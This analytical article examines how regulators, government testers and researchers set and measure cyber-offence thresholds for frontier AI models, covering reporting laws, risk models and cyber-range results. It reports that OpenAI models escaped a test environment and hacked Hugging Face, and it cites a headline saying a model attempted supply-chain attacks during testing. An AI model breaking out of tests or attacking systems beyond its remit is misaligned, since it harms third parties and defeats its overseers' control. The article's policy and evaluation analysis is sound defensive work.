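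This arrangement gives developers a reason to keep their commitments vague. The Attorney General can enforce a promise to treat a model as dangerous once it breaks into a specified test network, so a developer risks much less by promising a "holistic judgment" instead. A developer may also rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days.

### Which attacks developers must report

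European reporting duties extend to ordinary crime. Under recital 115 of the AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, providers are to report when "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". Samwald and colleagues count use by people other than the signatory. They also require a report when the model led to the incident only indirectly, or when the signatory has reasonable grounds to suspect that it did.

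The most relevant category is "a serious cybersecurity breach", which expressly includes cyberattacks. The signatory must report such a breach to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities within five days of becoming aware of its model's involvement. It may not become aware until months after the attack.

The chapter does not define "serious" or "led to" precisely. A model surely contributed to a breach if it wrote the exploit, and did not if it only corrected the spelling in a ransom note. Many cases fall between these two, and the developer makes the first decision about them. OpenAI's staff, for example, investigate a possible incident and then work out whether the law requires a report.

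The first report must cover the harm, the victims, the chain of events and the model's involvement, as far as the company knows them. A later report adds an analysis of the causes, including what the attackers typed and which safeguards failed or were bypassed. This information is much of what an outsider would need to compare the case with a threshold, but it does not include uplift.

California requires developers to report only a "critical safety incident". The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, as well as tampering with model weights, theft of weights, or loss of control of a model if someone dies or is injured. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. The developer must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services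 (Cal OES) within 15 days, or an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The public can also file reports through a portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach but allows 72 hours to report a safety incident.

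The table applies the European and Californian texts to five kinds of event. The entries follow the wording of the texts, which a regulator might read differently.

| Event | EU Code | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers use a model to cause serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Report within 2 days | Report within 15 days if the model acted without meaningful human oversight and the harm is catastrophic |
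| Criminals direct a model in thefts from several companies | Report within 5 days if the breach is serious | No duty |
| A model under test breaks into another company without instructions to do so | Report within 5 days if the breach is serious | Report within 15 days if someone is hurt, the harm is catastrophic, or the model dangerously deceived its developer |
| Outsiders steal a model's weights | Report within 5 days | Report within 15 days if death or injury results |
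| Criminals use a model in an attack that fails | No separate report, but the company should track near misses | No duty |

The situation in the third row has already happened. In July 2026 OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This was much closer than most crimes are to the autonomous cyberattack that California's lawmakers had in mind. Yet SB 53 did not cover it, as Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, and Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called that a mistake.

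OpenAI has since asked California to amend the Act. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wants it to require developers to monitor models in training or testing for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. This would address models that break out of tests, but not the case in the second row of the table, where criminals use a released model and the developer does not have to tell the state.

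Even where there is a duty to report, the public may learn nothing. European reports go to the authorities. The Code requires signatories to publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce risk. California exempts incident reports from its public records law and will instead publish yearly reports with anonymised, aggregated information. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first as due on 1 January 2027.

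Neither set of rules requires anyone to publish an account of a particular misuse case. For example, a developer could report a serious theft to the EU within five days and comply fully without publishing anything. Developers released most of their public accounts voluntarily.

### Government testers without a pass mark

Two government bodies test models for hacking ability and publish some of what they find. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a research organisation within the British government's technology department, which set it up in 2023 to evaluate advanced AI but not regulate it. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the standards agency NIST. In June 2025 the Commerce Department tasked it with making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of abilities that could threaten national security, including cyber abilities.

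UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in July 2026. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places the model "significantly below the most recent frontier cyber-capable models" and above GLM-5.2, until then the most cyber-capable open-weight model. These rankings don't establish whether the model is too dangerous to release, because a model well behind the leaders may still be able to do everything that worried people about the leaders a year earlier.

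The testers also made one absolute finding, that Kimi K3 could, when directed, autonomously attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once it had a foothold in the network. Apart from needing a foothold, this is very close to Google DeepMind's original autonomy level, which concerned fully automated attacks on organisations with limited security. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

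Under a company framework, a finding like this would start a decision about safeguards or release, but the assessment has no such consequence. UK AISI and CAISI published it on 23 July without recommending whether Moonshot should release the weights, which it planned to do by 27 July.

There are good reasons to separate measuring a model's capabilities from permitting its release. Developers may share a model more readily with testers who cannot block its release, and the testers can report an awkward result without having to decide a company's future. Others can then act on the results. The EU Code, for instance, requires signatories to consider relevant information from the international network of AI safety institutes if the AI Office has endorsed the network for that purpose. But a result has no effect if no regulator or company uses it.

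Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) uses knowledge of AI capability differently, to advise organisations that might be attacked. Peter Haigh's December 2026 post for the centre, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, warns that progress in frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". Such advice doesn't need a threshold. A hospital deciding how quickly to install patches needs to know that attackers are becoming faster and more capable, but it gains little from knowing whether a particular model counts as High or Critical.

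### Yellow and red lines in China

The most developed Chinese thresholds are in the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, published in July 2025 by the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. For each risk, the framework sets a yellow line as an early warning and a red line for risk it treats as intolerable. A model below the yellow line is in a green zone and suitable for routine release with monitoring. A model between the lines needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model crosses the red line, its developer should suspend development or deployment.

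The framework's lines depend on where people will use a model and who might threaten harm with it, as well as what the model can do. They are therefore closer to risk thresholds than OpenAI's levels are, since the same ability could be tolerable in one setting and not in another. The laboratory applies the framework to many companies' models, whereas OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote their frameworks for their own models. In the first technical report, also from July 2025, the laboratory found that none of the models it tested had crossed the yellow line for cyber offence.

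The February 2026 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues) tested 13 models from Chinese and American companies. Citing Google, it divides cyber offence into uplift and autonomy. It measures uplift with capture-the-flag exercises, in which an AI agent has to break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. The models solved easy and medium exercises quickly but consistently failed those that required long planning or complex reverse engineering (working out how a program operates from its finished form). They tended to succeed on the first try or not at all.

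These exercises are a weak measure of uplift because the agents worked alone. To measure uplift directly, the researchers would have had to give people the same exercises with and without a model. Their test of autonomy is better suited to what it measures. They gave models 32 simulated environments across four scenarios, in which a model had to analyse a vulnerability and develop a working exploit without human help.

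The abstract of the February edition does not assign any model to a zone, so readers cannot quickly tell from it whether the yellow line was still uncrossed. The result on long planning was soon out of date. One of the 13 models was a version of Moonshot's Kimi K2. Five months later, UK AISI and CAISI found that its successor completed a simulated 32-step attack in one of ten attempts.

China's official documents are less specific than the laboratory's framework. In September 2024, the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued the AI Safety Governance Framework, which warns that AI can automate cyberattacks and make them easier to launch. The document lists tasks such as finding vulnerabilities, cracking passwords and writing malicious code, but does not state how well a model must perform them before its developer has to withhold it.

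## How risk models connect a capability to an amount of harm

Companies and governments have mostly set their cyber thresholds without deriving them from an estimate of harm. OpenAI's framework describes the harm the company fears and the ability it rates as High, but contains no calculation linking the two. A developer could instead derive a threshold by deciding how much additional harm is tolerable and working back to the ability that would cause it. This requires a risk model, a calculation that estimates harm from its causes.

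### Attempts, success and loss

A simple risk model for cyberattacks multiplies three numbers:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance of success × average loss per success

Suppose criminals make 200 attempts a year to extort money from mid-sized manufacturers, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $2 million. The expected harm is $20 million a year. Then a new AI model comes out, attempts rise to 300 a year, and 8% of them succeed. If the average loss stays the same, the expected harm is now $48 million a year, and the AI model has added $28 million.

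The extra attempts alone would add $10 million, and the higher success rate alone would add $12 million. Together they add $28 million because the higher success rate also applies to the 100 new attempts. A developer that estimated each effect separately and added them up would underestimate the total.

An AI model can increase the number of attempted attacks by enabling new attackers or letting existing ones work faster. It can raise the chance of success by supplying better exploits or more convincing emails. It can raise the loss from a successful attack by helping intruders find the most valuable data or attack richer victims. It can also reduce harm if defenders use it to fix their software sooner.

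Suppose a government decides that an AI model may add at most $20 million a year to these losses. The total must then stay below $40 million, so if attackers make 300 attempts and each success causes $2 million in losses, no more than about 6.7% of attempts may succeed. The capability threshold is whatever ability would raise the attackers' success rate from 5% to 6.7%, and the developer has to find a test that detects it.

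The answer depends heavily on the inputs. If experts can only narrow the success rate with the AI model to between 6% and 12%, the added harm is between $16 million and $52 million, which could be within the limit or far over it. An error in the average loss also changes the threshold. If the true average loss is $3 million, harm without the AI model is $30 million, the limit allows total harm of up to $50 million, and the highest acceptable success rate drops to about 5.6%.

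Average losses are hard to estimate because a few attacks cost far more than the rest. An average of $2 million could come from 99 attacks that cost $1 million each and one that cost $101 million. With ten successful attacks a year, an attack that expensive would happen about once a decade, so someone with five years of records might well estimate the average at $1 million.

### Where AI removes a costly bottleneck

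The formula uses a single chance of success, but an intruder has to complete several steps, and an AI model may help much more with some than with others. Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind estimated what each phase of an attack costs and built a method for finding the phases where AI would matter most. They argue that the main danger is that AI could make some phases far cheaper, when those phases have been so expensive that only well-funded groups could mount complex attacks.

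They first chose seven representative types of attack, including phishing, malware, denial of service (flooding a system until it stops working) and zero-day attacks. They compare the set to the basket of goods economists use to measure inflation, because they want to track how the price of the same attacks changes as AI improves.

The second stage is to identify which phases of an attack are bottlenecks, using past attack timelines and expert estimates. In the third, the researchers test whether an AI model makes those phases easier. They can measure how long the model takes compared with a person without AI, how reliably it succeeds, how much skill its user still needs, and how easily it can repeat the task against other targets. Finally, they combine the results into a "cost differential score" for the model.

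Since weaponization averaged 36% of an attacker's resources, an AI model that halved the cost of this phase would make an attack 18% cheaper. The method does not establish how many more attacks criminals would mount at that lower cost. Attacks might increase sharply if the ransom barely covered the cost before, or hardly at all if few people are willing to take the legal risk. The published results also fall short of the plan, consisting mainly of the share of hacking exercises that one Google model solved, with a heat map of potential savings by phase. A solved exercise shows that the AI model can do the task, but not how much money an attacker would save.

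Some companies include attackers' costs in their thresholds. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the University of California, Berkeley, gives two examples. The AI developer Magic set a threshold at a tenfold reduction in an expert attacker's cost of finding new zero-days or breaking critical infrastructure. Meta's threat scenarios compare the cost of an automated attack with the black-market price of the same service.

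A bottleneck study can show how hard it would be for an AI model to meet a threshold of a tenfold reduction in attack costs. In the Google estimates, weaponization and reconnaissance together took 55% of the resources, so a model that did both for free would cut the cost of an average attack by only about half. To reach the threshold, it would also have to save money in most of the other phases.

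### From test scores to probabilities

To use the formula, a developer has to know what a test score implies about real attacks. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray et al., 2025) points out that no existing cyber benchmark connects its scores to concrete threats, such as a model running a ransomware attack by itself.

A larger group led by SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, tried to connect capability to harm using expert judgement. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine risk models, each combining a type of attacker, a type of target and a method. The scenarios range from an amateur redirecting invoice payments to a leading state agency stealing secrets. The group kept only scenarios in which it expected AI to help noticeably, so the nine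 models can't be used to estimate how many kinds of attack AI affects.

Murray and colleagues split attempts into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each makes per year, so their formula has four factors instead of three. To estimate the chance of success, they listed the ATT&CK tactics that an attacker must complete in each scenario. An attack succeeds only if every tactic does, so they estimated each tactic's probability of success assuming the previous one had worked, then multiplied the probabilities.

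Multiplying the chances of success for each step shows the effect of a bottleneck. If an attack has three steps with a 90% chance of success and one with a 10% chance, the whole attack succeeds 7.3% of the time. If AI makes one of the easy steps certain, the figure rises to 8.1%. If AI instead raises the hard step from 10% to 20%, the figure doubles to 14.6%. An attacker may also have several ways to complete a step. Two independent techniques with chances of 30% and 20% give a 44% chance that at least one works, which is the sum of the two chances minus the 6% chance that both work.

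The group first estimated each factor for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help. It used figures from governments, police, security companies and the press, many of them two or three years old, and had an expert review each risk model. It then considered two dozen cyber benchmarks as measures of AI ability and kept two. Cybench has 40 hacking exercises, which the group ranked by how long the fastest human team took. BountyBench has 40 real vulnerabilities from companies' programmes that pay outsiders to report flaws. Common reasons for rejecting the other benchmarks were that they used multiple-choice questions or had an AI model do the marking.

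For each factor, the group chose whichever of the two benchmarks seemed more relevant and described an AI model's ability by the hardest task it could complete. Experts then estimated the factor for an attacker using such a model. In a hypothetical case with invented figures, an expert told that attackers without AI get into a network 30% of the time might estimate 35% with a model that solves only the easiest task and 60% with one that solves the hardest. The experts used their judgement, not a formula, to turn a benchmark score into a probability.

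Human experts did this for one scenario, ransomware against small firms. The group approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The full scenario required 50 estimates from each expert, based on ten factors and five tasks per benchmark. The group skipped factors that were already at least 85% likely to succeed without AI. For each estimate, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They first worked alone, then discussed their reasons in a workshop and estimated again. This is a version of the Delphi method, a common way of collecting expert judgement.

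The group combined the experts' answers by Monte Carlo simulation. The computer picked one expert at random, drew a value for each factor from the range that expert considered plausible, multiplied the values, and repeated this many times. The result was a spread of possible losses instead of a single figure.

The result depends on the width of an expert's range as well as on the best guess. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the group used a distribution whose average is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6, and fitted the two limits to the expert's answers. If the limits are 200 and 700 attempts and the most likely number is 300, the average is 350. The expected harm is therefore higher when an expert cannot rule out a very bad outcome, even if the best guess stays the same.

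Human experts estimated only the ransomware scenario, because collecting human estimates for all nine scenarios would have taken too long. For the other eight, the group used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five different cybersecurity experts. It also ran these simulated experts on the ransomware scenario to compare them with the human experts. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The human estimates implied a much larger increase in total risk than the simulated ones did, in some cases more than ten times as large.

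### What the SaferAI models found

Using the best AI models of October 2025 raised the estimated losses in seven of the nine scenarios. The increase was largest for amateur phishing. The estimates fell for elite espionage and for ransomware against large companies.

Murray and colleagues give two reasons for the falls. The simulated experts thought the AI tools of the time might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Their ranges were also narrower than those in the estimates without AI, which removed some of the very large losses and lowered the average. The second reason is a flaw in the method, so the falls are weak evidence that AI hindered spies.

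The group found no consistent relation between an attacker's skill and the benefit from AI. If that is right, a threshold that covers only help for amateurs, or only attacks on hardened targets, would miss part of the risk. No single factor of the four drove the increase in every scenario. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, because the simulated experts expected police attention and a shortage of infrastructure to limit it. Eight of the nine scenarios rely on simulated experts, so these patterns need checking with human experts.

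The risk models leave out new defences because the group thinks attackers will probably adopt AI sooner than defenders. They also assume that every attacker has full use of the AI model's abilities. The group suggests that a later version could multiply the estimated harm by the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards. In the manufacturers example, if only a quarter of the attackers got past the safeguards, the added harm would fall from $28 million to about $7 million, which is below the $20 million limit.

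### Updating a threshold as evidence arrives

The SaferAI group expressed its risk models as Bayesian networks. Jackson and colleagues propose using such networks to set cyber risk thresholds and to monitor how close AI models are to them. They object that company thresholds classify a model as either dangerous or safe, when the evidence usually supports only a probability.

A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities, called nodes, joined by arrows that show which ones influence which. Each node has a set of possible states. A node with no arrows leading into it has a starting probability for each state, called a prior. Every other node has a table that gives the probability of each of its states for every combination of states of the nodes that influence it.

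A hypothetical network with two nodes shows how evidence changes a risk estimate. The first node is whether an AI model writes phishing emails as well as an expert does, which has a prior probability of 40%. The second is whether an employee opens the email. The chance of that is 30% if the writing is as good as an expert's and 12% if it isn't, so the overall chance is 19.2%. Evidence that raises or lowers the 40% moves the overall chance in the same direction.

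The developer now runs a test that an expert-level model passes 90% of the time and a weaker one 20% of the time. When the AI model passes, the probability that it writes at expert level rises from 40% to 75%, and the chance that an employee opens the email rises to 25.5%. An outcome can also change the estimate of the model's capability. If an employee opens an email before the test is run, the probability that the model writes at expert level rises from 40% to 62.5%.

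When data is scarce, Jackson and colleagues would treat an expert's estimate as if it were a set of observations. An estimated success rate of 20%, given a weight of 50 cases, counts as 10 successes in 50 attempts. If investigators then observe 30 successes in 50 real attempts, the combined estimate is 40 in 100, or 40%. A more confident expert's estimate gets more weight, so it takes more real cases to change the result.

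Their case study on phishing starts from a sample threshold, which is crossed when AI models change attackers' methods faster than defenders can adapt or cause a rapid shift in the threat. They admit that this wording has some of the vagueness they criticise in company thresholds. They then break it down into measurable factors, such as how convincing and well targeted AI-written messages are, how far AI automates a campaign, and how well filters work.

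Some of the figures come from published research. In one cited experiment, 54% of recipients clicked on phishing messages from an automated tool, matching the rate for human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing messages. An AI model in the same study detected 97.25% of phishing messages with no false alarms. Another cited figure is the number of phishing attacks, which rose from about 275,000 in the second quarter of 2020 to 1.13 million in the same quarter of 2025. This increase is poor evidence about AI because the count includes all phishing and starts more than two years before ChatGPT appeared.

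The example network ends with whether an employee opens a malicious email, so even with every probability filled in, it would cover only the start of an intrusion. To quantify the harm, the researchers would have to add stolen credentials, movement through the victim's computer systems and the eventual loss. The case study does not calculate whether any AI model has crossed the sample threshold.

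Jackson and colleagues claim that Bayesian networks are "one practical route" to measurable thresholds. They say that no standard method exists for turning test results into probabilities. The SaferAI group used expert judgement for this step. Jackson and colleagues also say that society has to decide how much risk is intolerable and that statistics cannot settle the question.

### Misuse cases as data

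Records of misuse already influence these risk models, because the SaferAI group started from Google DeepMind's seven types of attack when it chose its scenarios. It also assumes full access on the grounds that determined attackers can get around safeguards, and cites a report by Anthropic as evidence.

The next table shows what misuse cases can contribute to each input.

| Input | What misuse cases can supply | What remains unknown |
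|---|---|---|
| Choice of scenarios | Which tasks attackers give to AI models | Uses that nobody has detected or tried |
| Attackers and attempts | A minimum count for one developer's service | Attackers who use other models or none |
| Chance of success | Examples of steps that worked | How many similar attempts failed |
| Loss per success | Some ransom demands and recovery costs | Losses that victims keep secret, and rare disasters |
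| Access past safeguards | Proof that some attackers got through | How many gave up or went elsewhere |
| Harm added by AI | What the AI model did | What the attacker would have done without it |

Unreported failures matter most when estimating the chance of success. Murray and colleagues note that attackers reveal little, and usually only about attacks that worked, while victims can report only the attacks they detect. If someone updated the 20% estimate above with 50 published cases, all of them successes, the combined estimate would rise to 60%, but the true rate would still be unknown because nobody counted the failures. A developer could partly fix this by counting every attempt it detects on its service, including failed ones, but it would still need information from victims to learn how many attacks succeeded.

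Loss figures can also misstate harm. Jackson and colleagues describe an extortion campaign in which a criminal used an AI coding agent against 17 organisations and demanded up to $500,000. Victims may have paid less than the criminal demanded, and neither the demand nor any payment includes what they spent on repairs or lost while their systems were down.

Jackson and colleagues also suggest using misuse cases to check a finished network. The builders would enter what people knew before a campaign and see whether the network predicted it. This check is useful if the network assigned the campaign a probability near zero. But a 10% estimate could be right whether or not the campaign happened, so the builders would need many cases to judge whether their probabilities were sound.

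### The objection that the numbers are guesses

These calculations can make guesses look precise. Murray and colleagues concede that no objective data links a benchmark score to an attacker's chance of success, so the calculations depend on what experts believe. The experts did not always use the information they had. One expert's estimate for attacks with AI was a third of the figure for attacks without it, apparently because the expert overlooked the second figure. Another gave the same answer for every task, however hard. Experts whose views were far from the group's average did not reliably give wider ranges, which suggests that some were overconfident.

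The modellers reply that people who set thresholds without numbers are guessing too, and that published numbers let experts find exactly where they disagree. For example, two people arguing about whether an AI model gives "meaningful" help may never discover that they agree about the exploits but disagree about how many criminals would use them. If the factors are written out, they can see this and look for evidence on the number of criminals. The modellers also point out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses expert judgement to estimate the risks of power plants.

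The nuclear comparison is limited because attackers change their methods in response to defences and the police, while mechanical parts such as valves do not adapt. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that cybercrime changes quickly and that risk models will need constant revision. They recommend using their figures for comparisons, such as which defences to strengthen first, and advise against basing decisions on the exact values.

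That advice is sensible, but it limits how useful risk models are for thresholds. If every estimate is ten times too high, the ranking can still be right, but an AI model may wrongly exceed a threshold based on a fixed amount of harm. In the manufacturers example, one group of experts might estimate that the AI model adds $28 million a year in harm and another $2.8 million, a gap like the largest ones between the human and simulated experts. With a limit of $20 million, the first group would restrict the model and the second would release it.

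Murray and colleagues say the ideal evidence would come from controlled studies that compare attackers' success with and without AI. Such studies are expensive, and nobody can run a realistic one on elite state hackers. The studies also measure only the AI models that exist at the time, while a developer setting a threshold needs to know about the next model.

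## What controlled tests of models measure

In most tests of hacking ability, a model works alone on a prepared task and the testers count how often it succeeds. Unlike someone studying a criminal's attack after the fact, testers can choose the task, remove the model's safeguards and record failures as well as successes. But a good score is evidence about a threshold only to the extent that the task resembles what the threshold describes. The table lists the main types of test, roughly from least to most realistic.

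| Test | What the testers provide | What counts as success | Threshold wording it could support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag task | A small system with a planted weakness | Finding a hidden piece of text | None directly, though a low score is evidence against the higher levels |
| Exploit-writing benchmark | Software with a flaw that someone has already found | A working exploit | The exploitation half of OpenAI's High clause on vulnerabilities |
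| Search for new flaws | Current software or hardware with nothing planted | A new flaw, or a security goal reached by any route | The same High clause in full, and the zero-day branch of Critical if the targets are many, critical and hardened |
| Cyber range | A simulated network and a goal | Reaching the goal, or the number of steps completed | Google DeepMind's 2024 autonomy level if defences are weak, OpenAI's High or Critical if they are strong |
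| Uplift trial | The same task for two groups of people, only one of which has the model | More successes, or faster ones, in the group with the model | Google DeepMind's 2024 enablement level, and "substantial uplift" in OpenAI's Tier 2 |

### Tasks that isolate one skill

Capture-the-flag tasks are easy to grade because a model that produces the hidden text has evidently broken in, so nobody has to judge the quality of its work. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that its models' success rate on these tasks had risen from 27% with GPT-5 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released about three months later.

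UK AISI has a suite of 96 short tasks and uses 70 of them for comparisons over time. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* grades these 70 by the experience a person would typically need to solve them. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, such as a data analyst. Another 25 require one to three years in the field, 19 require three to ten years, and the eight expert-level tasks require ten years or more. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. UK AISI found that by April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was succeeding at expert-level tasks 73% of the time.

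That score does not make Mythos Preview equivalent to a person with ten years' experience. An experienced attacker also knows which of a company's thousand machines is worth attacking, whereas the designers of these tasks have already chosen the target.

Scores also depend on how many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) testers allow per attempt. UK AISI's long-running comparison allows up to 2.5 million, while its tests of recent models on the harder tasks allow 50 million. A model that fails a task under the lower limit may succeed under the higher one.

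Results also depend on how many attempts a model gets. If a model solves a task in 30% of attempts and each attempt is independent, its average score is 30%, but it has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. The 83% figure is the better guide to what an attacker can do when he is testing an exploit on his own copy of a program, because he can fail repeatedly without anyone noticing. On a live network, each failure may set off an alarm, so his chance of success is closer to 30%.

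### Writing exploits for known flaws

In an exploit-writing benchmark, testers start from known vulnerabilities and ask the model to write working exploits. This task is close to the weaponization phase, the largest single expense in the attacks whose costs Rodriguez and colleagues estimated.

OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the ExploitBench benchmark. The model scored 39.0% on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, and 42.4% on ExploitGym, a harder benchmark.

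The drop from 100% to 39% has at least two possible causes. Researchers often publish detailed accounts of old flaws, and if the model's training data included some of them, part of the 100% reflects memorization. The newer flaws may also be harder to exploit. Testers could separate the two causes by comparing the model's results on flaws of similar difficulty from before and after its training data ends.

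Either way, 39% is the more useful figure for a company worried about a flaw that became public last week. The risk is also greater than it sounds, because an attacker doesn't need an exploit for every new flaw. The Equifax intruders needed only one, and a working exploit can be used against every organisation that has not installed the patch.

None of these scores is enough to show that a model meets OpenAI's High clause on vulnerabilities. That clause requires a model to automate both discovery and exploitation, and the benchmark's designers had already found the vulnerabilities.

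### Current software with nothing planted

Irregular, a company that tests models for OpenAI, runs a suite called FrontierCyber, in which a model is given current off-the-shelf software and hardware and a security goal that Irregular can verify. Irregular does not plant a vulnerability or plan a route to the goal. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on the suite. Astra's success rate was 63% on the easy challenges and 30% on the medium ones, compared with 14% and 15% for Sol. Since Sol did about as well on both, the labels may be a poor guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model.

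Irregular also recorded no successful attack on a fully hardened target and found that Astra was no better than Sol at evading detection. These results are significant evidence that Astra cannot break into every target.

Gooding writes in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that Astra found exploitable zero-days in browser and operating-system targets on its own. This is stronger evidence than a benchmark score in one respect, because the model cannot have memorised a flaw that nobody knew. It bears directly on the zero-day branch of the Critical threshold, but that branch requires exploits "of all severity levels" in "many" hardened critical systems, and a few successes do not show that either condition is met.

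Discoveries are also hard to turn into a success rate. If a model searches ten programs and finds serious flaws in two, the other eight may contain flaws that it missed or no flaws that anyone could find. A benchmark built from known flaws avoids this problem because every task has a solution, but it also reveals that a solution exists. Irregular's tasks fall between the two, because Irregular can count how many goals a model reached, but some of the goals it missed may have been impossible.

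Over two weeks, UK AISI's engineering, security and cyber teams used several models to look for misconfigurations in a staging copy of its research platform. UK AISI says they found and fixed several real issues. The exercise is good evidence that models are useful outside artificial tasks, but it doesn't show how much the models contributed, because the staff knew the system and no second team searched it without models.

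### Attacks from start to finish in a cyber range

A real intruder has to link many skills and recover when something fails. UK AISI built a range called The Last Ones to test this. It simulates a company network with about 20 machines in four sections, and the attack has 32 steps. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Models typically get ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, and a run that stops early still earns credit for the steps completed.

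Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in April 2026, succeeding in three of ten runs. A newer version succeeded in six of ten, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in three of ten. The newer Mythos also solved Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no model had completed before, in three of ten runs. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* notes that GPT-5.5's result made it unlikely that the gains were limited to one family of models.

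The newer Mythos version succeeded in six of ten runs and the older one in three. The newer version may well be better, but this is weak evidence, because ten runs per version are too few for fine comparisons. If the nine successes were distributed at random among the twenty runs, the two versions would differ by at least three successes about 37% of the time.

Completion rates can also make progress look more sudden than it is. If a model has a 95% chance of getting through each of 32 independent steps, it completes the whole range 19% of the time. At 98% per step, it completes the range 52% of the time. The jump is still real for an attacker, who gets most of the value at the end of the attack.

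The conditions in The Last Ones favour the model. Its designers planted the vulnerabilities and arranged them in a sequence that leads to the goal. The model starts out connected to the network, which nobody is defending, and faces no penalty for setting off alerts. A model that completes the test comes close to Google DeepMind's 2024 autonomy level, which concerned attacks on organisations with limited security. Success is weak evidence about OpenAI's levels, because the network is not even reasonably hardened.

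### Zero Energy

UK AISI spent five months designing, building and securing a harder range, called Zero Energy. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that UK AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. Two of that year's models solved it the first time UK AISI tested them.

The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. UK AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. Unlike in the earlier ranges, nobody planted a way through the network. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the aim as testing whether models can "autonomously discover and exploit an attack path" in a network whose security design had been reviewed by experts.

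Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* describes a test network with three separately administered parts, for a company's ordinary business, systems management and research. Its protections include a dedicated machine for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software on each computer that blocks malicious activity. The model started on a machine connected to the network but had no login and no internet access. The testers told it to gain administrative control of the research part and gave it no other guidance.

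AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models solved the range in every completed run and that GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra completed 11, after an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

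A model that succeeds in all twelve test runs might still fail sometimes. If its true success rate were 78%, it would have about a one in twenty chance of succeeding in all twelve, and it would still succeed in most attempts.

The $168 cost is low compared with the labour the model might replace. Rodriguez and colleagues priced expert time at $500,000 a year, or about $250 an hour for a 2,000-hour year, so $168 buys roughly 40 minutes of it. An attacker would have other expenses, including getting hold of a model without its safeguards. Some newspapers instead compared the five months UK AISI spent building the range with the five hours of the fastest run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) rightly objects that this compares building a test with passing it. The relevant comparison is with the time a skilled human team would take to break in.

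How the models got in may matter more than their speed. UK AISI reported that the models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. It had not seen this behavior in its ranges before. A model that can investigate an unfamiliar system may find a way into a network that is not vulnerable to any known technique, where a model that can only repeat those techniques would fail.

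### What Zero Energy leaves out

A misconfigured router in the range gave the models more access to internal systems than UK AISI intended, so they could reach protected services without first taking over the machines that face the outside world. UK AISI says the models unintentionally began from "a position of assumed compromise" (quoted by Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). Security professionals often test networks from such a position on purpose, because they expect some intruder to get a foothold eventually. Because the models started with this access, the results are much weaker evidence about breaking into a network than about moving through it and gaining control of it. The next version of the range will have two starting points, one outside the network and one inside.

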